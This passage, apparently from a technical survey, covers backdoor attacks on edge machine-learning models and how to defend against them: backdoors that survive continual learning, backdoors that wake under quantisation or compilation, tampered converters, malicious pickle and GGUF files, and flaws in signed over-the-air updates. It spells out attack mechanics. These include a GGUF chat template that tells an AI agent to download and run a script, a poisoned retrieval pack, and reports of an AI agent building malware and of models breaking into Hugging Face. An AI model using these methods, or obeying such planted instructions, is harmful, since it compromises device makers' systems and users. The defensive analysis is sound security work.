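Guo and colleagues first confirmed that ordinary backdoors fade even under continual learning. In one test, BadNets and two other attacks failed after the model learned two or three new tasks, each of which added new image classes.

They then looked for parts of a network that later training changes little. In one network, the 200 neurons that mattered most for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 over four more tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random. Their *latent* attack puts the backdoor in the more stable kind of neuron. The attacker controls the training of only one task, and the other tasks are trained without tampering.

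The attack's success rates ranged from 82% to 95% across 36 combinations of network, dataset and continual-learning method, with five or ten tasks in each. A backdoor placed in random neurons failed from the second task on. An orange ball also worked as a physical trigger, with success rates of 82% and 86% under two methods.

Their *blind* attack also lasted, but this is weaker evidence of persistence because the attacker changes the code that calculates the loss, and that code runs again at every update. *Amnesia* therefore classes it as an attack that intervenes in every task. Since the poisoning continues, the result does not conflict with the claim that models recover after poisoning stops.

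The latent attack does conflict with it, but only for an attacker with unusual access. A supplier of pretrained weights can choose which neurons store the planted behaviour, but someone who stages scenes in front of a camera cannot. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to cameras. Guo and colleagues mostly used small pictures and added new classes at each step, whereas a camera maker's update usually contains more examples of the same vehicles. Such an update may change the neurons that the attack relies on.

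When Lin and colleagues tried the latent attack against four other continual-learning methods, its success rate ranged from 9% to 68% across three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than plain BadNets under all four methods. These results suggest that the attack depends heavily on the setup, but each figure comes from a single training run. The results also do not measure whether the planted behaviour fades, because the scenario allows poisoned samples in every task.

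### The evidence from IoT systems

In June 2026, Salish and Kuniyilh published one of the few experiments aimed at IoT systems. They trained a small network to separate normal traffic from attacks, using a rule that protects important weights. A second network generated triggers designed to move those weights in the same direction as clean data would.

The researchers poisoned between 5% and 25% of one class. With 20% poisoned, the model's F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.7 on data with the trigger. On clean data, the score was 0.91 according to the paper's text but 0.93 according to its table. A model without a backdoor scored 0.94.

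That discrepancy is small, but the study has larger problems. It uses only one dataset. The clean score was lowest, at 0.87, with the least poison and rose with more poison, the opposite of what one would expect. The attacker supposedly controls only a few sensors but can also see the loss on every training sample, which would normally require access to the maker's server.

More importantly, Salish and Kuniyilh did not measure how well the backdoor worked after further clean updates. Their conclusion that continual learning makes backdoors persistent is therefore based on the general argument about replay and protected weights.

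### Learning that stays on one device

Some devices learn locally and send nothing back. Wingarz and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the maker trains a model centrally and the device then adjusts it on private data. In *test-time adaptation*, the model adjusts while in use, usually without labels. Corrupting this learning is an attack on training, but it affects only one device.

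How long it lasts depends on what the device changes. Many networks rescale their internal signals using an average *μ*, and a device can adapt by updating that average with the value *x* from each new frame:

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-m)\,\mu+m\,x$$

Suppose *m* is 0.01 and someone shines a lamp into a camera long enough to shift the average. Once they stop, half of the shift disappears within 69 frames, or about 14 seconds at five frames a second.

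A camera that retrains on its own answers may not recover so easily. If a van with an odd pattern parks in view every day and the camera labels it as empty road, each new frame becomes another training example with the wrong label. The error may last until someone resets the camera or an update from the maker overwrites the local weights. It could survive an update designed to keep local adjustments.

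In the earlier illustration, an attack on one device lasted ten days and caused an expected 60 harmful decisions. If local learning kept the attack going for 180 days, the expected number would be 1,080, far more than the 16.2 for a fleet-wide backdoor with a rare trigger. The attack would still affect only one device, but if the camera also takes part in federated learning, it may pass the mistake on to the rest of the fleet.

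### Tests on real update schedules

The rare-trigger backdoor in the earlier illustration causes an expected 0.09 harmful decisions a day across 10,000 cameras. The expected total is about 5.4 if the backdoor stops working after two monthly updates, and about 65 if it lasts two years.

In a convincing test, researchers would plant one backdoor in a vehicle detector, stop the poisoning, and then follow a real manufacturer's update schedule for a year or two. After each update, they would show the physical trigger to the camera and record how often it still worked. Survivability, as Li and colleagues define it, would provide a common measure, and several runs would show how much the results depend on chance.

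The test would have to compare four training methods: retraining from the archive, training on new footage alone, replay, and weight protection. Researchers would run each one with the poisoned clips left in storage and again with them removed. The test should include both a latent backdoor in downloaded weights and a backdoor planted by ordinary data poisoning. In a federated version, the researchers would withdraw the malicious devices at a known round and keep measuring whether the backdoor lasts.

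Real footage matters because simulated change can be misleading. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the digits kept rotating in one direction, so the model was never retrained on data like the original. A street camera records summer scenes again every year, and training on familiar scenes may remove a backdoor more slowly.

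## Converting a model for the device: what quantisation, pruning and compilation do to a backdoor

Before releasing a camera, its maker usually rounds the trained model's weights (quantisation), may delete some of them (pruning), and translates the network into code for the camera's chip (compilation). A backdoor from training usually survives these steps, though further training may remove it. An attacker can also design a backdoor that starts to work only after conversion, or tamper with the conversion software so that it adds one to a clean model. In both of these cases, testing the model before conversion may not reveal the backdoor.

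### What conversion changes

A model with a million weights takes up 4 megabytes at 32 bits per weight, 1 megabyte at 8 bits and half a megabyte at 4. The difference matters on the smallest chips, which have a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a few megabytes of storage, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*. They give the usual rule for quantising a weight *w* as

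$$\hat w=s\cdot\text{clip}\!\left(\left\lfloor \frac{w}{s}\right\rceil,\;n,\;p\right)$$

Here *s* is the step between neighbouring values the device can store, and the brackets mean rounding to the nearest whole number. The clip function keeps that number between *n* and *p*, typically −8 and 7 at 4 bits.

Suppose the quantisation step is 0.1 and a weight is 0.24. Dividing gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the device stores 0.2, with an error of 0.04. Rounding up would store 0.3, with an error of 0.06, only slightly worse. A single rounding choice hardly matters, but converting a model with a million weights involves a million of them.

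Makers can also shrink a model by pruning it, which sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. Low-rank approximation, another option, replaces a large table of weights with two smaller ones whose product is nearly the same. Compilation then turns the network into machine code, merging and reordering its operations to suit the chip.

### Ordinary backdoors survive rounding

Pandey and Ye (*Quantization Blindspots*, 2025) planted the BadNets backdoor in two image classifiers, one trained on everyday objects from CIFAR-10 and the other on German traffic signs. After quantisation to 8 bits, the backdoors worked on 99.8% and 99.4% of pictures with the trigger, the same rates as before. At 4 bits, the traffic-sign backdoor still worked 99.3% of the time. The CIFAR-10 backdoor worked 91% of the time, even though quantisation had cut that model's accuracy on clean pictures from 91% to 53%.

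The 8-bit figures may overstate the attack's success. By default, the PyTorch function that Pandey and Ye used converts only fully connected layers, and their network, ResNet-18, has just one. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, also rounded the convolutional layers, which make up most of such a network. Their ordinary backdoors worked on 94% to 100% of triggered pictures at 8 bits. But they had trained these models to keep the backdoor at every precision, which an attacker who only supplies poisoned pictures can't do.

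Pandey and Ye's main finding is that none of the five detection methods they ran on both classifiers found the backdoor at 8 bits. At full precision, only Neural Cleanse had found it, in both classifiers, so the fall in the detection rate from 20% to 0% reflects the failure of one method.

Neural Cleanse flags a class when the trigger-like pattern it finds for that class is unusually small. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the pattern for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, against a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye think that rounding distorts the landscape the tool searches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that common software can't compute gradients for quantised models, so the ten identical results could also mean that the search never progressed.

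The 4-bit tests support that suspicion. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights but stored them as ordinary floating-point numbers, which keeps gradients available. Neural Cleanse again detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, but it missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy had collapsed.

Pandey and Ye advise makers to scan a model before quantising it. This is sensible for a backdoor that already works at full precision.

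### Backdoors that wake when the maker compresses the model

Scanning first doesn't help if the backdoor is still dormant. Hong and colleagues demonstrated such a backdoor in 2021 in an attack called Qu-ANTI-zation, and Tian and colleagues did the same with pruning that year. The attacker trains a model to meet two conditions on pictures that contain the trigger *δ*:

$$f_{\theta}(x\oplus\delta)=y,\qquad f_{Q(\theta)}(x\oplus\delta)=y^{*}$$

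When the input contains the trigger, the model gives the correct answer *y* with its original weights *θ* but the attacker's answer *y\** with the compressed weights *Q(θ)*. The loss function has a term for each condition, so the attacker repeatedly compresses the model during training and checks how both versions behave.

For example, suppose the trigger switches on 100 of an artificial neuron's inputs, each with a weight of 0.26, and the neuron fires when the total exceeds 28. At full precision the total is 26, so the neuron does not fire. Quantising with a step of 0.1 rounds every weight up to 0.3, so the total becomes 30 and the neuron fires. In an ordinary model, some weights would round up and others down, and most of the errors would cancel out.

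Evans and Tanner reproduced both attacks in January 2026 and added one based on low-rank approximation. The table gives their average results for ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Compression | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantising to 8 bits | 1.3% | 99.1% | 56.9% | 56.3% |
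| Pruning 10% of weights | 0.7% | 98.6% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Reducing the last layer's rank from 200 to 190 | 0.7% | 99.4% | 58.3% | 57.2% |

Accuracy drops by about a percentage point at most, as a manufacturer would expect from ordinary compression. But the attack doesn't always work. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the backdoor stayed dormant at 8 bits, with an attack success rate of 13%, and became active only at 4 bits. In a VGG16 network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate at 8 bits averaged 73% but varied enormously from run to run.

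MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, became reliably malicious only after the researchers pruned half its weights. Evans and Tanner explain that the network has many tiny weights that matter little, and that pruning removes these first.

They also proved a limit below which compression cannot change a model's answer. Let *γ* be the gap between the model's score for the correct class and its next-highest score on one picture, and let *L* measure how strongly the scores react to changes in the weights. The answer can change only if

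$$\gamma\le\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert Q(\theta)-\theta\rVert_2$$

In one example, the gap was 2.55 and *L* was about 564. Pruning 10% of the weights made the right-hand side 1.61, which was too small to change the model's answer. The answer changed when 17% of the weights were pruned. This calculation applies to one picture and uses an estimate of *L*. A maker who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat the calculation for pictures that contain it.

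An attacker needs considerable control over training to plant a dormant backdoor. Evans and Tanner poisoned 20% of the training set and controlled the loss function, which a supplier of pretrained models could do but a labeller could not. If the maker fine-tunes a downloaded model before converting it, this will also change the attacker's weights, which may spoil the attack.

### A converter that plants a backdoor

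Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed QuRA, an attack that doesn't require interfering with training. It assumes that the attacker has altered the rounding code in a quantisation tool or works for a company that converts models for others. The maker supplies a clean model and calibration data, a small sample of typical inputs that the tool needs to work out the range of values inside the network. In the CIFAR tests, the calibration data consisted of 512 unlabelled pictures.

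The altered tool makes copies of these pictures and adds a trigger to them. For each weight it then chooses a number *v* between 0, which means rounding down, and 1, which means rounding up, so as to minimise

$$L_{\text{acc}}(v)+L_{\text{bd}}(v)$$

The first loss measures how far each layer's outputs on the clean pictures move from the original model's. The second measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer on the copies. A further penalty pushes each *v* to exactly 0 or 1 by the end.

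For many weights, the rounding direction that helps the backdoor also works for clean images, so the tool can round them that way. Where the two directions conflict, it favours the backdoor for a small share of the weights (3% at 4 bits in the image tests) and uses the rest to restore accuracy. The effect builds up from layer to layer.

The next table gives the results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The accuracy changes are in percentage points, relative to normal quantisation at the same precision.

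| Network | Success at 4 bits | Accuracy change | Success at 8 bits | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 96.2% | −1.87 | 70.9% | −11.82 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | −0.86 | 83.6% | −0.39 |
| ViT (a small vision transformer) | 99.98% | +4.36 | 99.9% | −0.45 |

A maker who compared the tampered 4-bit VGG-16 with a normally quantised one would see an accuracy loss of less than one point. The tampered vision transformer was more accurate than the normally quantised version, because QuRA optimises its rounding while plain quantisation rounds to the nearest value.

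An attacker has less room to alter weights at 8 bits because the quantisation steps are smaller. If a layer's largest weight is 0.7, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits but only about 0.0055 at 8 bits, so rounding a weight the wrong way changes it about 18 times less. To compensate, the 8-bit attack gave the backdoor priority for 20% of the conflicting weights, which sometimes reduced accuracy enough for a device maker to notice. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 53% to 20%.

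But quantising to 8 bits did not protect the vision transformer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute its weakness and VGG-16's to a simpler structure with more adjustable weights per layer.

Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine image models that QuRA had altered, which is more evidence that quantisation alone does not stop it from detecting backdoors. It flagged none after the researchers changed how QuRA generates its triggers.

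### Compilers, honest and otherwise

A compiler can add a backdoor without changing the model's weights. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models, to insert a pattern detector and a switch into the compiled program. When the detector finds the trigger, the switch replaces the model's output with the attacker's. The backdoor worked every time and had no effect on clean inputs.

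For images, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in which the colour values differ by a single unit, too little to see. With three colour channels, the patch involves 300 yes-or-no choices, so a tester would practically never hit on it by chance. Inspecting the program is not much easier, because in an infected language model the code that detects the trigger added only about 600 lines to a function that already had 12,000.

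An attacker could get such a compiler into use by offering precompiled models, distributing the compiler as a ready-made program, or contributing support for a new chip to an open-source project. The trigger is less practical than the backdoor. Clifford and colleagues concede that image compression or random noise could disable it, and a pattern printed on a car is very unlikely to reach the model with every pixel value intact. They add that a malicious compiler could be built around other triggers, which might include ones that still work when captured by a camera.

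*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack that doesn't need a malicious compiler. Compilers reorder calculations to save time, and with floating-point numbers the order affects the result. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When the researchers compiled three ordinary models, the outputs changed by tiny amounts and no prediction changed on 100 test pictures.

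Their attack magnifies such a difference. The attacker sets a threshold near the start of the network so that, when a picture contains the trigger, a signal stays below the threshold in the original model but rises above it in the compiled one. The attacker also trains the later layers to respond to that signal with the chosen answer. Across six models, three official compilers and two types of hardware, the backdoor worked on every triggered picture after compilation. Four detection tools did not detect the backdoor before compilation, and the original and compiled models always gave the same answers on clean pictures.

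The study of ordinary models used an Intel server processor and an NVIDIA graphics card, not the kind of chip found in a small camera. A microcontroller running a fully quantised model mostly adds whole numbers, and the order of addition normally does not affect the total. The attack is therefore more relevant to phones and gateways that run floating-point models.

Chen, Peng and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. These are unplanted patterns that make the compiled model disagree with the original. The researchers started from inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so a tiny difference was enough to change the answer. A natural trigger is therefore less useful to an attacker than a planted one, which can override a confident answer.

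### Repairing and checking the converted model

Dormant backdoors depend on the attacker predicting how each weight will be rounded, so a maker can disrupt them by rounding differently. In the neuron with 100 weights of 0.26, rounding half of them down would bring the total to 25 and keep the neuron inactive. EFRAP, a defence from 2024, changes the rounding directions in this way, while LAC, from the same year, corrects the signals inside each layer.

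Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, proposed a method in June 2026 that leaves the quantisation tool alone. Their method, QVec, quantises the model once, records how far each weight moved, and shifts the original weights the opposite way before quantising again:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\big(Q(\theta)-\theta\big)$$

A weight of 0.26 moves up by 0.04 when it rounds to 0.3. With *α* at 0.5, the correction lowers it to 0.24, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.29 would drop only to 0.285 and still round to 0.3. The correction therefore changes the rounding direction for the weights that rounding moved furthest and leaves it the same for most of the others.

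On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec reduced the success rate of the Qu-ANTI-zation attack from 98.24% to 0.14% and lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. The table compares the defences on three other models under the same attack at 8 bits.

| Model and dataset | No defence | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 96.6% | 47.5% | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 99.7% | 6.8% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
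| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 96.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

QVec did best on two of these models and worst on the one designed for phones. Among the values of *α* that preserve accuracy, the published procedure selects the one with the lowest attack success rate, but a maker can't measure that rate without knowing the trigger.

An attacker who knew about QVec could add extreme weights to weaken the correction. When Yang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, QVec still cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 8%, and the attack itself had lowered the model's accuracy to 61%. They say QVec isn't meant to defend against ordinary backdoors or tampered converters such as QuRA.

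To catch a tampered converter, Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the quantised weights with the originals. If the converter is supposed to round to the nearest value, no error should exceed half a step unless clipping caused it. With a step of 0.1, storing 0.24 as 0.3 would break that rule, since the error is 0.06. However, some legitimate converters deliberately round the other way to preserve accuracy, and a maker who uses one would have to look for suspicious patterns instead. EFRAP, a defence against dormant backdoors, creates the same difficulty, so using it can make a tampered converter harder to spot.

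Pandey and Ye also recommend testing the exact configuration that will run on the device. The camera maker would load the release file onto the same model of camera and repeat the accuracy and backdoor tests there. Whether these checks can find a backdoor depends on how it got in.

| Origin of the backdoor | Scan before conversion | Comparison of quantised and original weights | Scan of the converted model |
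|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | May find it | Shows nothing unusual | May find it, if the scanner supports quantised models |
| Dormant backdoor in a supplied model | Likely to miss it | Shows correct rounding | May find it |
| Tampered quantisation tool | Finds a clean model | May reveal the wrong rounding | May find it, unless the attacker has adapted the trigger |
| Tampered compiler | Finds a clean model | Shows nothing unusual | Likely to miss a long, precise trigger |

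Compiled code is the hardest to scan, because it usually lacks the functions that compute gradients. Clifford and colleagues considered running each input twice, once with added noise, and comparing the outputs. This would roughly double the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. They conclude that makers of safety-critical products should reject precompiled models and closed compilers that nobody can verify, and should be able to trace every step from the data to the finished program.

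### How far a bad conversion spreads

A maker can clean its footage, train its own model and scan the result, and still send a backdoor to every camera if an attacker controls the conversion step. Conversion rewrites the weights or produces the code that runs them, so the attacker has the kind of write access that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues associate with lasting damage. The early part of the pipeline therefore includes data, training and every later tool that changes the model before release. If the maker signs the model after conversion, the signature covers any backdoor in the converted model too.

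A tampered converter can also outlast a backdoor in the training data. Retraining on clean footage doesn't help, because the converter puts a backdoor into each new release. The attack ends only when the maker replaces the converter and reconverts the model.

The reach of an attack on a conversion tool depends on who uses the tool. A fleet with two generations of hardware needs two conversions, so an attack on the compiler code for one chip affects only the cameras with that chip. A compromised quantisation tool that many makers download could affect several fleets at once, although the attacker would still have to get the trigger in front of their cameras.

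## Model distribution and over-the-air updates: what a signature does and does not protect

After conversion, the camera maker signs the finished package so that each camera can check where it came from. The maker's release software computes a cryptographic hash of the package and uses a private key to turn it into a signature. Every camera holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A camera with the simplest updater accepts a package *m* with signature *σ* if

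$$\text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},\,H(m),\,\sigma\big)=\text{true}$$

where *H(m)* is the hash that the camera computes for itself. Any change to the package after signing makes the check fail.

### From the registry to the camera

Many device makers start with weights from a public model registry such as Hugging Face. The build server packages the weights, the maker signs the package with its signing key, and the update server sends it over a cellular or other radio link. On the camera, a small program called the loader checks the package and installs it.

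| Point | What an attacker gains there | What the maker's signature does |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | A chance to supply backdoored weights, or to run code on the maker's computers | Nothing, since the maker later signs its own product |
| Build server | Control over the next release | Vouches for the altered model |
| Signing key | The power to make packages that every camera accepts | Vouches for the attacker's packages |
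| Update server | Control over which package each camera is offered, and when | Stops altered packages but not old ones |
| Radio link | The power to block or delay updates, and to replay old ones if the camera doesn't authenticate the server | Stops altered packages but not old ones |
| Device loader | The power to skip the check on one camera | Nothing |

An attacker who steals a signing key still needs a way to deliver packages to devices. Compromising the build server is more useful, because the manufacturer then signs and delivers the altered model itself. On the device, the unauthenticated interface on three types of Flock camera might let an intruder replace the machine-learning model without using the update channel.

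Model registries are also exposed to attack. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's frontier models broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 through the software that processes uploaded datasets. The article mentions no altered model files, but a device maker that trusts a download because it came from a well-known hub also relies on that hub's security.

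### Model files that run code

Loading a model file saved in pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, can run an attacker's program. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading software carries them out in order. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with values from the file. These instructions normally rebuild tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

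*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found Pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two Hugging Face models whose code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider control the computer. The harmful instructions came at the start of each file, and the rest was broken. Hugging Face's scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so the fault stopped it before it looked for them. Loading software runs each instruction as it reads it, so it would have run the harmful ones before reaching the fault. PyTorch's default loading function could not open the files' compression format, and ReversingLabs thought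 the models looked like a trial of the technique. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner.

Scanners also produce false alarms. In tests by Qin and colleagues, the same scanner wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. A restricted loader, which runs only approved functions, is safer but less convenient. One rejected 36 of 51 harmless models from the YOLO family of object detectors, which a camera maker might well want to use. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but they also assembled the test set.

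Makers can avoid most of this by using formats that hold only data. Safetensors stores the weights and a description of their layout, and its loader rejects a file containing bytes that the description doesn't account for. GGUF, a common format for running language models on small computers, is less strict. It carries a chat template, a short program that formats the user's input before it reaches the model, and GGUF loaders ignore anything after the last block of weights.

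Attackers have used both features. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site, which found five malicious GGUF models. The title overstates the finding because it counts the models' 2,428 downloads as victims, and one person may account for several downloads. In the largest campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of two model files, then days later rewrote their templates so that the models' output would direct users to run a command that unpacked it. A second attacker added a backdoor without changing the model's weights, using a template that responded to a trigger phrase by instructing an AI agent to download and run a script.

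A maker that inspected one of the first attacker's models before he rewrote the template would have found nothing wrong with the template. It can protect itself from later changes by recording the hash of the version it inspected and refusing any file with a different hash. The hidden program would still be in the inspected file, but nothing would run it.

A safe weight format doesn't help if the repository also supplies code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November. An AI agent published fake models whose settings file directed the loading software to a password-stealing program, which ran before the software read any weights. The attack worked only if the user had switched on a setting that allows code from the repository to run. The agent first infected its own machine.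 Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

Mascellino describes flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library that let a repository run code even with that setting off. The library has about seven million downloads a month. It checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another. In one variant, an attacker could change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026 by moving the check to the moment of loading.

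Malicious model files mostly threaten the device maker's computers. A microcontroller that runs a model as compiled C code has no Python interpreter to attack, and a Windows program would not run on a camera. But an engineer who opens a malicious file on the build server may give an intruder control over what the maker signs. The maker can reduce this risk by opening downloaded models on an isolated machine and copying only the weights to the build server.

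### Why an old signature is still valid

Suppose version 7 of the camera's model fails to detect vehicles with a certain sticker, and the maker fixes the fault in version 8. Anyone who saved the version 7 package can offer it to a camera. The file is unchanged, so its signature is still valid, and a camera that checks only signatures will replace version 8 with version 7.

A version counter prevents this. The maker puts a sequence number *n* inside the signed part of each package, and the camera stores the highest number it has installed. It accepts a new package only if

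$$n_{\text{new}}>n_{\text{installed}}$$

A camera running version 8 therefore rejects version 7, and the attacker cannot relabel the old package as version 9 without invalidating its signature. The camera has to store its version number where an intruder or a factory reset can't lower it, for example in a trusted execution environment.

Without a counter, withdrawing a bad model may not end its effects. In the earlier illustration, a backdoor triggered by a common object caused an expected 180 harmful decisions if the maker withdrew the model after two days. An attacker who then reinstalled that model on just 50 cameras for 60 days would cause an expected 0.9 × 50 × 1 × 60 = 2,700 more.

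### Expiry, revocation and separate keys

An attacker who controls the update server or the radio link can also withhold version 8. The counter doesn't help, because the camera never receives a newer number and so can't tell that it is out of date. To detect this, the maker can regularly sign a short statement that names the latest version and carries an expiry date. If the statement expires before a new one arrives, the camera can raise an alarm and keep working. A one-day limit reveals the problem quickly but causes false alarms whenever the cellular link fails, while a 90-day limit gives the attacker up to three months. The camera also needs a clock that the attacker can't set back.

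If somebody steals a signing key, the maker has to revoke it by telling every camera to stop trusting it. The maker must sign that message with a second, better-protected key, so that the thief can't use the stolen key to approve its replacement. An offline camera will keep trusting the stolen key until it reconnects. Some makers save computing power by checking updates with the same secret key in every device instead of a public key. Anyone who extracts that key from one device can sign updates for all of them, which is how researchers built a worm that could spread between smart lamps.

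The Update Framework (TUF), a general design for secure software updates, divides responsibility among four roles. *ASSURED* (2018), a study of updates for embedded devices, lists them as root, targets, snapshot and timestamp.

| Role | What its key signs | Where the maker can keep the key |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for each role | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the model packages | Offline |
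| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists of packages | On a server |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement naming the latest snapshot | On a server |

The timestamp key has to be online because it signs so often. An attacker who breaks into the update server may get that key and use it to hide new releases, but cannot sign their own model.

The maker can protect the important roles further with threshold keys, which require several signatures for each decision. If a release needs two of three keys, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of stealing each, his chance of getting enough is

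$$3(0.01)^2(0.99)+(0.01)^3\approx 0.03\%$$

Threshold signing loses its benefit if all three keys are on the same laptop. It also does not protect against a tampered build server if three honest employees sign whatever the server produces.

Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain many small computers called electronic control units. *zk-ScalHard* (2026) calls Uptane the current industry standard. One repository holds the signed software images, and a second, the director, selects the images each vehicle should install. Every control unit signs a report of what it is running, and a primary unit sends the reports to the maker. *ASSURED* explains that the primary also checks all the signed information for units too weak to do so. Those units check only the director's instructions, so they depend heavily on a primary that has not been compromised.

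More reports mean more data to send and verify, which *zk-ScalHard* identifies as a bottleneck in cars with many control units. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) says that third parties stay in continuous contact with the carmaker to run updates, so the carmaker also has to decide which of those companies may sign what.

A well-designed update system can still fail during installation. *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) cites two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback because the car did not check enough while installing the software. Researchers have since tested parts of Uptane more rigorously. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes a project that mathematically verified security properties of an Uptane client's code and ran the client on a Raspberry Pi 3B.

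### Nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi 5

*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) measures how effective these additional checks are on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer. The device ran a language model offline and answered questions from a stored collection of 950 text passages. Its updates were "knowledge packs", which contain documents and a search index but no model weights. The checks on a pack's origin and age would work the same way for a model.

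Feretzakis and Papaspyridis compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted any pack with matching file hashes and a signature from a key stored on the device. The layered one also checked the pack's sequence number and expiry date, whether the key had been revoked, and whether the pack suited the installed embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. They tested both on a valid update, nine attacks, and a poisoned pack with a genuine signature.

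| Pack offered to the device | Basic verifier | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pack with an index from another build | Rejects | Rejects |
| Older pack | Accepts | Rejects |
| Current version issued again | Accepts | Rejects |
| Expired pack | Accepts | Rejects |
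| Pack built for another embedding model | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but labelled with the current one | Accepts | Rejects |
| Poisoned pack with a valid signature | Accepts | Accepts |

The basic verifier let through six of the nine attacks, and the layered verifier let through none. The extra checks raised the median time only from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. Preparing the passages for search took almost 29 minutes on the device, so it makes sense for the publisher to do that work and for the device only to verify the result.

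The attack with the mislabelled key came from a mistake in the researchers' code. Their first layered verifier checked the signature against every key on the device, including the revoked one, but then checked revocation only for the key named in the pack. Someone with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in it, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw during review, changed the code to check the signature only against the named key, and reran all the tests. A maker could easily make the same mistake, and testing with ordinary valid and invalid packs would not reveal it.

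The perfect score mainly shows that each check works, because most of the attacks each correspond to one check. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also assumed, without testing, that an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number or swap the files between verification and use.

### A poisoned update with a valid signature

To make the poisoned pack, the researchers chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated it and gave a wrong answer, then added all 150 passages to the collection. They signed the pack with the publisher's real key, as a deceived or dishonest publisher might.

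The number of correct answers fell from 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave a different answer to one. A relevance filter let the poisoned passages through because they closely repeated the questions. Two tests of whether the passages supported the answer stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. The added passages equalled about 16% of the original collection, and the study did not look for the smallest amount that would work.

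Nobody can check a vehicle detector's weights by reading them, as an editor could have done with these passages before signing. A maker therefore depends on the imperfect scans and tests described earlier to judge whether a model is safe to sign.

### Apple's updatable models

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) studies 1,137 CoreML files from Apple's operating systems. CoreML is Apple's system for running machine-learning models on its devices. Eleven of the files carry a flag that allows further training on the device. These eleven are copies of three models, which predict a user's interactions, the bandwidth available for streaming, and whether the user will engage with a widget.

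Agyemang and colleagues found no signature or checksum that the system verifies when it loads an individual model. On a test device, they changed 16 bytes in the interaction model's weight file, and the prediction flipped for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. A 64-byte change to the widget model reversed its prediction on every input they tried. The system loaded both altered files without reporting an error.

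The risk is limited because the files are on a system volume that Apple signs as a whole and the device verifies when it starts. Even an intruder with full administrator rights on an ordinary device cannot write to that volume. The researchers used a jailbroken virtual iPhone, one with Apple's restrictions removed, and still had to make the volume writable first. A restart restored the original models. They argue that an attacker who controls the start-up process could make the changes last, but they did not demonstrate this.

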